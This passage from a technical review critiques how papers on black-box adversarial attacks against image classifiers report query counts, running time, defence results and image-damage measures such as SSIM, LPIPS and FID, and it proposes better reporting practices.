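ODS-RGF needed about half as many queries as ordinary Square Attack, but more than ten times as many as the version with substitutes. That version's mean of 117 queries combines two very different groups of images. If the images left for Square Attack took at least its usual average of 2,317 queries, they made up at most about 5% of the total. The other 95% or so needed no search, so the result depends mostly on how well the four substitutes matched the attacked classifier.

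The strongest baseline can be one that uses less information. Suya and colleagues adapted Square Attack to targeted attacks on a classifier that returns only its top class and that class's score. With up to 100,000 queries, their version clearly beat the version of NES designed for this setting. But SignFlip, which ignores the score and uses only the label, did better than both over most of that query range. If they had compared only the two score-based attacks, the adapted Square Attack would have looked like the best available.

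Query counts also omit the attacker's computing time. Bayesian optimisation, for instance, fits a statistical model to all the results so far and uses it to pick the next query. This can save queries, but the model gets slower and needs more memory as results accumulate. Suya and colleagues compared one such attack, BayesOpt, with a much simpler search called RayS, using only the top label from Inception-v3. BayesOpt succeeded more often at small query budgets, but RayS succeeded much more often in the same running time.

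With full scores, there was no such trade-off, as Square Attack beat BayesOpt on both queries and running time. These tests used 100 images, and running times depend on hardware and code quality, so a small difference would mean little. Suya and colleagues recommend reporting both query count and running time, because an attacker who pays for each query has different priorities from one who can query a model freely on their own machine.

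Iteration counts can't replace time measurements, because one attack's iterations may take longer than another's. SMI-FGSM and MIDI-FGSM both rely entirely on transfer from substitute models. SMI-FGSM did slightly better after 100 iterations each, but MIDI-FGSM was nearly twice as fast and did better when both had the same amount of time.

Suya and colleagues also warn against tests that are too easy. With a bound of 16/255, Square Attack fooled Inception-v3 on about 35% of images with its first query. Success on these images doesn't help compare search methods, because the attack had not yet received any feedback. The researchers recommend adding targeted attacks, smaller bounds and adversarially trained classifiers, where differences between attacks are easier to see.

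### When the classifier disturbs its scores

Some defences change the scores an attacker receives. They make the mean query count over successful attacks even less reliable, because they can block attacks on hard images and leave only the easy ones in the average.

*Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Qin, Fan and colleagues, 2021) adds fresh Gaussian noise to every image before the classifier processes it, so the same image gets slightly different scores each time. On ResNet-50, noise with a standard deviation of 0.02, or about five brightness levels on a 0–255 scale, lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 74.9% to 73.0%.

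The tests used 1,000 ImageNet images and a cap of 10,000 queries. SimBA had an L2 bound of 5, and the other attacks had an L-infinity bound of 0.05. The attacks were tuned against each defence, which is a more demanding test of the defences than using default settings. The last two columns are calculated from the reported results, with each failure counted as 10,000 queries.

| Attack | Success, no defence | Success, noise | Mean, own successes, no defence | Mean, own successes, noise | Mean, all images, no defence | Mean, all images, noise |
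|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | 100% | 89.9% | 77 | 82 | 77 | 1,083 |
| NES | 100% | 75.5% | 1,032 | 3,042 | 1,032 | 4,746 |
| SignHunter | 97.0% | 68.6% | 264 | 661 | 556 | 3,593 |
| Bandits | 98.0% | 46.4% | 329 | 391 | 523 | 5,541 |
| Parsimonious | 100% | 46.0% | 348 | 2,436 | 348 | 6,520 |
| SimBA | 71.9% | 38.8% | 1,235 | 825 | 3,698 | 6,440 |

The noise lowers SimBA's success rate from 71.9% to 38.8% and raises its mean query count over all images by 74%. Its mean over successes falls by a third, however, so judged by that figure alone, the attack would seem to need fewer queries. Square Attack's mean over successes barely changes, but its failures raise its mean over all images about fourteenfold.

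In *Random Logit Scaling*, Square Attack's mean query count over successful attacks fell from 74 to 14 as its success rate roughly halved. If failures had been counted as 10,000 queries, the mean would have risen to about 5,200.

Papers on these defences also need to state whether the budget limits queries or iterations, because an attacker who submits each candidate several times and averages the results uses extra queries. Qin and colleagues tested NES on ImageNet with and without averaging, keeping the noise level and attack settings fixed. With one submission per candidate, NES failed on 76.2% of images. With ten, it failed on 69.1% when they raised the query budget tenfold, but on 78.1% when they kept the budget at 10,000. The Square Attack tests on CIFAR-10 in *Random Logit Scaling* limited iterations instead of queries, so averaging ten submissions gave the attack up to ten times as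 many queries.

Comparing defences raises another problem, because defended classifiers differ in their accuracy on unaltered images. Qin and colleagues also attacked an adversarially trained ResNet-50 with 61.6% accuracy on unaltered images. Square Attack failed on 15.9% of the test images, compared with 10.1% for the ordinary network with added noise. If both rates cover only images that the classifier initially got right, the adversarially trained network keeps about 9.8% accuracy under attack and the noisy one about 7.4%. The adversarially trained network would then be 2.4 percentage points more accurate under attack, but it is 11.4 points less accurate on unaltered images. Combining adversarial training with stronger noise raised the failure rate to 38.6%, or about 22% accuracy under attack, but lowered accuracy on unaltered images to 58.2%.

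*Dashed Line Defense* reports the accuracy that remains after an attack instead of the attack success rate. The conversion is

success rate = 1 − (accuracy after attack / accuracy before attack),

provided the attack leaves alone the images that were already wrong. The 61.7% accuracy that the AAA defence kept against an ordinary search would mean a success rate of 23% if the classifier started at 80%, but 35% if it started at 95%. Without the starting accuracy, a reader can't compare the result with a table of success rates.

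### Was the success checked again?

With random noise, a classifier may misclassify an image on one query and classify it correctly on the next. Qin and colleagues count an attack as successful when the margin drops below zero. Their main text does not mention submitting the final image again, so some of the successes may have been due to chance.

Long attacks have more chances to get lucky. Suppose the noise gives each query a probability p of returning a wrong label, even though the search has made no progress. The probability of at least one wrong label in n independent queries is

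1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If p is 0.1%, this probability is about 10% after 100 queries and 63% after 1,000. An attack that stops at the first negative margin would count every such case as a success.

Noise lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by 1.9 percentage points, so the classifications of at least 1.9% of the unaltered images must have changed from right to wrong on a single submission. These images probably lie close to a decision boundary, and an attack pushes other images towards one. Without a second check, the published success rates may therefore make the noise defence look weaker than it is.

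Whether one lucky misclassification should count as a success depends on what the attacker needs. One wrong answer may be enough to get a picture past an upload filter, but an attacker who needs a picture to fool the classifier repeatedly would gain little from one that it gets wrong once in a thousand submissions. A test could cover both cases by reporting the first success and then submitting the final image, say, 100 more times with fresh noise. The share of wrong labels would measure the adversarial example's reliability. These extra queries should not be included in the attack's query count, because they play no part in finding the image.

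Random Logit Scaling and AAA don't change the top label, so an image that is misclassified once will be misclassified again if the attacker resubmits exactly the same pixel values.

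## How papers measure damage to the image

Visual damage is harder to check than attack success because it depends on what a person sees, so papers use norms, SSIM, LPIPS and FID in place of human judgement. When researchers have asked people to judge the damage, norms have matched their answers poorly. LPIPS has matched them better, though on a limited range of attacks, and SSIM scores have not reflected some damage that most viewers noticed.

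### Equal norms, different pictures

*Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (Sen, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 32 attack papers and found that 27 used pixel norms. Half of the 27 did so because earlier papers had, and the others gave no evidence that norms match human perception.

*On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) tested whether a small norm guarantees that an altered picture still looks like the same thing. The 399 participants, recruited online, each saw 25 small images and picked one of ten labels for each. Some participants saw unaltered images, some saw ordinary adversarial examples, and some saw images altered to mislead people as well as the classifier. A researcher made the misleading digits by hand in a photo editor. For CIFAR-10, the attack steered the ordinary examples towards high SSIM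 and the misleading ones towards low SSIM.

| Size of the change | Dataset | Human accuracy, unaltered | Ordinary adversarial | Made to mislead people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, 4% to 5% of pixels | MNIST | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2 of 6 | CIFAR-10 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L-infinity of 0.1 | CIFAR-10 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

At the same L2 norm, people recognised 89% of one set and 57% of the other, so SSIM contains information that the norm lacks. But the changes were very large, since an L2 norm of 6 on a CIFAR-10 image is about 28 brightness levels per value, more than three times the common bound of 8/255. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that smaller changes might not mislead people at all. Their test also measures only whether people still recognise the object, so a picture covered in white dots could easily pass.

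Sen and colleagues studied how strong a change to an image must be before people notice it. Participants looked at a photograph of a panda, a macaw or a cat and pressed a key to strengthen an alteration until they could just see it. The analysis covers the 42 of 68 participants who passed every attention check.

The median participant noticed a change to 288 red values in the cat picture at 62 brightness levels when the values were scattered randomly, but at 37 when they were around the eyes. No pixel norm can explain this difference, because norms do not depend on where the changed values are.

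The pattern of the change mattered even more on the macaw. Participants noticed a PGD perturbation at a median L2 norm of 4.1, or about 2 levels per value, but they noticed a shift of every value towards mid-grey only at 17.3, or 8.5 levels per value. A bound of 8/255 therefore doesn't make a change invisible to someone who can switch between the original and the altered image.

People seem to agree with one another about image similarity. Salamati, Soudjani and Majumdar (2019), in *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples*, showed 20 people up to 20 altered versions of an image and asked them to pick the five closest to the original. Their choices were consistent but differed from a ranking by the L1 norm.

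### A visibility index that rewards extra noise

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *A frequency-driven black box adversarial attack method*, show three perturbations with the same L2 norm, 12.8. One comes from PGD, one from their own attack and one is a solid patch, which is much the easiest to see. To capture the difference they propose a normalised disturbance visibility index:

NDV = 1000 · ‖δ‖₂ / (‖δ‖₀ + γ),

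where γ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Dividing by the number of changed values raises the score of a concentrated perturbation.

But the same division can also improve an attack's score when the attack does more damage. Suppose a patch changes 5,000 values in a 224 by 224 image and has an L2 norm of 12.8, which gives an NDV of 2.56. If the attacker also changes each of the other 145,528 values by one brightness level, the L2 norm rises to 12.9, but the NDV falls by a factor of 30, to 0.086. The patch is still as obvious as before, and the rest of the image is slightly worse.

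For an attack that changes every value, NDV is the L2 norm divided by a constant, so it ranks such attacks in the same order as L2. Among the label-only attacks in the paper's tests on DenseNet-121, Boundary Attack had an L2 norm of 13.98 and an SSIM of 0.78, while GeoDA had an L2 norm of 32.99 and an SSIM of 0.87. GeoDA was therefore more damaging by L2 and NDV but less damaging by SSIM. Zhang and colleagues support their index with four sets of sample images, which is weak evidence that it follows human vision.

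### What a correlation of 0.94 covers

The best evidence for LPIPS comes from *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020). Participants saw an image for one second, a blank screen for a quarter of a second and another image for one second, then said whether the two images were the same. They gave about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs of ImageNet pictures, covering seven attacks at three strengths each. They called 4.1% of identical pairs different, so guessing had little effect on the results.

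For each attack and strength, Laidlaw and colleagues compared the average LPIPS with the share of "different" answers. The correlation was 0.94 when they computed LPIPS from AlexNet. Even LPIPS from an untrained network correlated better with the answers than the L2 norm did.

That correlation comes from at most 21 averages. It supports using LPIPS to compare the average visibility of these attacks, but LPIPS could rank individual images badly. Two of the seven attacks are built around LPIPS itself, and the others add faint noise, warp the image slightly, recolour it or change its JPEG coefficients. None of them repaints a few pixels, as BruSLeAttack does, or rebuilds the picture with a diffusion model. The study also computed LPIPS without its learned weights, so its values aren't on the same scale as those in most attack papers.

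Another weakness of measures computed from a network is that they can overstate the visible effect of a perturbation designed to fool that network. Sen and colleagues measured distances between images in the last hidden layer of Inception-v3, the network their adversarial perturbations targeted. On the macaw image, a barely noticeable PGD perturbation had a median distance of 13.6, while barely noticeable red dots had a distance of 1.8.

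LPIPS also uses earlier layers, which may make it less sensitive to this. It's still safer to compute LPIPS from a network other than the attacked classifier or the attacker's substitute model.

Sen and colleagues concluded that the L3 norm, which weights large changes more heavily than L2, fitted their data better than SSIM or Inception-v3's features. To compare measures with different units, they divided each distance by the same measure's distance between the original image and a black one. A measure that barely responds to small changes would rank well under this rule, so the ranking is weaker evidence than the thresholds.

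### Thirty viewers and two scores

The GreedyPixel user study lets readers compare SSIM and LPIPS with human judgements of score-based attacks. The table shows the 30 viewers' answers for ImageNet beside the scores Wang and colleagues report from their main test on ResNet-50. Viewers saw 50 images per attack, while the main test used 1,000.

| Attack | Bound | SSIM | LPIPS | Judged indistinguishable |
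|---|---|---|---|---|
| GreedyPixel | 4/255 | about 1 | 0.0002 | 49 of 50 |
| GreedyPixel, white-box | 4/255 | 0.997 | 0.0006 | 49 of 50 |
| GFCS | 4/255 | 0.978 | 0.0229 | 43 of 50 |
| AutoAttack, white-box | 4/255 | 0.955 | 0.0343 | 38 of 50 |
| GreedyPixel | None | 0.985 | 0.0232 | 20 of 50 |
| BruSLeAttack | None | 0.977 | 0.0616 | 2 of 50 |

AutoAttack has the worst SSIM in the table, but viewers passed 38 of its images and only two of BruSLeAttack's. Of the 14 pairs of attacks with different human results, SSIM puts three in the wrong order and LPIPS puts one. But the LPIPS scores of GFCS and the unbounded GreedyPixel are nearly the same, although viewers passed 43 images from one and 20 from the other.

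SSIM understates how noticeable isolated dots are because it averages over the whole picture, whereas a viewer needs to find only one bright dot to know that someone has altered it. With the original 11 by 11 window, each changed pixel falls inside at most 121 windows, so 50 pixels affect at most 6,050 windows, or about 13% of those in a 224 by 224 image. Even if every affected window scored zero, the average would be 0.87.

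The same score can also correspond to different amounts of visible damage on different datasets. GFCS on ImageNet and MCG on CIFAR-10 both have an SSIM of 0.978, but viewers passed 43 of 50 images from GFCS and only 8 of 50 from MCG. LPIPS is even more misleading, because it gives MCG a far better score (0.0013) than GFCS (0.0229). A threshold for "invisible" that works on ImageNet may therefore not work on smaller images.

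These counts are rough evidence. A total out of 50 doesn't show how much the 30 viewers agreed, and six attacks are too few to establish how well either measure works in general. But the gap between 38 and 2 is too wide for the choice of images to explain.

### When the measures disagree

*Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* reports nine image-by-image quality measures for its attacks. When SignHunter and Bandits are compared at up to 360 queries per image, one attack scores better on five of the measures and the other on four. The table shows six of the nine. DISTS and TOPIQ-FR, like LPIPS, compare features from deep networks.

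| Measure | Better when | Clean images | SignHunter | Bandits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSIM | Higher | 1 | **0.678** | 0.651 |
| LPIPS | Lower | 0 | 0.151 | **0.142** |
| DISTS | Lower | 0 | **0.146** | 0.148 |
| TOPIQ-FR | Higher | Not given | 0.604 | **0.635** |
| NIQE | Lower | 5.64 | 5.58 | **4.90** |
| BRISQUE | Lower | 17.58 | **14.92** | 17.61 |

SignHunter does less damage to the image than Bandits when measured by SSIM but more when measured by LPIPS, so a paper that reports only one of these measures could reach the opposite conclusion from a paper that reports only the other. Reporting more measures doesn't settle which attack is gentler, since even the three based on deep features give conflicting results.

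SignHunter's images score better than the untouched photographs on both no-reference measures, NIQE and BRISQUE. These measure how closely an image matches the usual statistics of natural pictures, and an alteration can improve that match while changing the picture, so a score near the clean value doesn't mean that the attack preserved the original.

FID can mislead in the same way. Two other attacks in the paper, DiffAttack and NatADiff, have almost equal FIDs of 65.4 and 66.1. DiffAttack edits the original photograph and has an SSIM of 0.664, but NatADiff generates a new picture from the class name, so its SSIM is only 0.179. One of the paper's own attacks has an FID of 57.6, slightly below the clean images' 57.8.

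FID also can't show whether a particular image is badly damaged, because it compares the average and covariance of features across whole sets of images. Ruining one picture in a set of 1,000 moves the average a thousandth as far as it moves that picture's own features. FID squares the shift in the average, so the picture adds only a millionth of its own squared distance to that term. An attack could therefore leave a few pictures unrecognisable with almost no effect on its FID.

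### An SSIM of 0.985 against an SSIM of 0.682

SSIM and FID can give very different measures of the damage an attack does to an image. NES inside the diffusion model, without guidance, has an SSIM of 0.682, compared with 0.985 for GreedyPixel without a bound. That SSIM indicates severe damage, but the diffusion attack's FID of 59.6 is less than two points above that of the clean images, which indicates hardly any.

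The two scores measure different things. GreedyPixel leaves most pixels unchanged, which keeps SSIM high, but viewers could tell 30 of its 50 images from the originals. The diffusion model redraws fine texture everywhere, which lowers SSIM even where the result looks natural. Sharif and colleagues similarly report that a slightly rotated or shifted photograph of a horse had an SSIM of only 0.36 with the original.

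As with PSNR, some of the diffusion attack's loss of SSIM comes from compressing and rebuilding the photograph. The paper gives no scores for rebuilding alone, but SimBA barely changes the compressed code, and its images still have an SSIM of only 0.721. If SimBA's small changes don't improve SSIM, rebuilding alone lowers SSIM by at most 1 − 0.721 = 0.279. With NES, the total loss is 0.318, so rebuilding accounts for at most 88% of it and the attack for at least 12%.

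The share of damage caused by rebuilding depends on the measure. SimBA's LPIPS is 0.077 and NES's is 0.109, so by LPIPS, rebuilding accounts for at most 71% of NES's damage. To find the true share, the researchers would need to run the same process with no attack queries and score the results.

Even with that correction, the figures couldn't be used to rank the two attacks. The GreedyPixel result comes from ResNet-50, while the diffusion result is an average over eleven classifiers and a different set of ImageNet photographs. The attacks also have different aims. An attacker needs to keep the changes small if viewers might compare the image with the original, but if they never see the original, the picture only needs to look natural.

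### Averages that leave out the hard images

Like a query average, a quality average depends on which images it includes. Hard images usually need larger changes, so an attack that fails on them can look gentler. Suppose two attacks produce these LPIPS scores on four images:

| Image | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.008 |
| 2 | 0.020 | 0.016 |
| 3 | 0.030 | 0.024 |
| 4 | 0.036, failed | 0.112 |
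| Mean over own successes | 0.020 | 0.040 |
| Mean over all images | 0.024 | 0.040 |
| Mean over images both solved | 0.020 | 0.016 |

B does less damage than A on every image where both attacks succeed, and it also succeeds on the fourth image, where A fails. Yet B's mean damage over successes is twice A's. Including A's failure in its average doesn't fix this, because A stopped before changing the fourth image enough to fool the classifier. An attack that never changed any image would have a perfect SSIM of 1.

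GreedyPixel's results suggest how large the effect can be. With the higher query caps that Wang and colleagues tested, its LPIPS rose from 0.0002 at 60.0% success to 0.0005 at 99.9%. If both averages covered successes only, the 399 newly solved images would have a mean LPIPS of

(999 × 0.0005 − 600 × 0.0002) / 399 ≈ 0.001,

about five times that of the first 600. The published scores have only one significant digit, so the ratio is approximate. If the averages include failures, as seems likely, the lower score is still too favourable, because the attack ran out of queries on 400 images.

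The simplest fix is to compare damage only on images that both attacks solved, and to state how many there were. This is fair to both attacks but says nothing about the images that only one of them solved. A second fix keeps every image in the calculation by counting an attack as successful only if the damage stays below a limit D:

S(B, D) = (number of images fooled within B queries with damage at most D) / N.

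A failure then counts as a failure at every D. In the example, both attacks score 75% at a limit of 0.03, and B reaches 100% at 0.112. The Saliency Attack paper used this approach with a single limit on its distortion score. Plotting S against several values of D would avoid the need to pick one limit.

### A minimal results table

The first column below lists what a reader needs to judge an attack's results. The other columns give what the two papers report for GreedyPixel and for NES in the diffusion model.

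| What to report | GreedyPixel, no bound | NES in the diffusion model |
|---|---|---|
| Test images and attacked classifier | 1,000 from ImageNet; ResNet-50 | 1,000 from an ImageNet-compatible set; average over eleven classifiers |
| Success rate on saved image files | 99.9% | About 73%, calculated from the drop in accuracy |
| Query cap, median and success curve | Cap 20,000; mean 980 | Cap 360 |
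| Perturbation bound, with its norm | None | 0.1 per number in the code in each round; none on pixels |
| Damage by at least two measures, with their settings | SSIM 0.985; LPIPS 0.0232 | SSIM 0.682; LPIPS 0.109; FID 59.6 |
| Images included in the damage average | Makes no practical difference at 99.9% success | All generated images |
| Human check | 20 of 50 judged indistinguishable | None reported |

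The settings used to compute a measure matter because papers can use the same name for different calculations. Sen and colleagues, for instance, computed SSIM with an unweighted 7 by 7 window instead of the original weighted 11 by 11 one. If an attack rebuilds the image, the results table also needs a row for the damage from rebuilding alone.

A direct comparison would run both attacks on the same photographs and the same classifier, then show the same viewers the altered versions of the photographs on which both attacks succeeded. Some viewers should see each altered image beside its original and others should see it alone, because the two attacks are designed to pass different tests. Mixing in pairs of identical images, as Laidlaw and colleagues did, would show how often viewers report a difference that isn't there.
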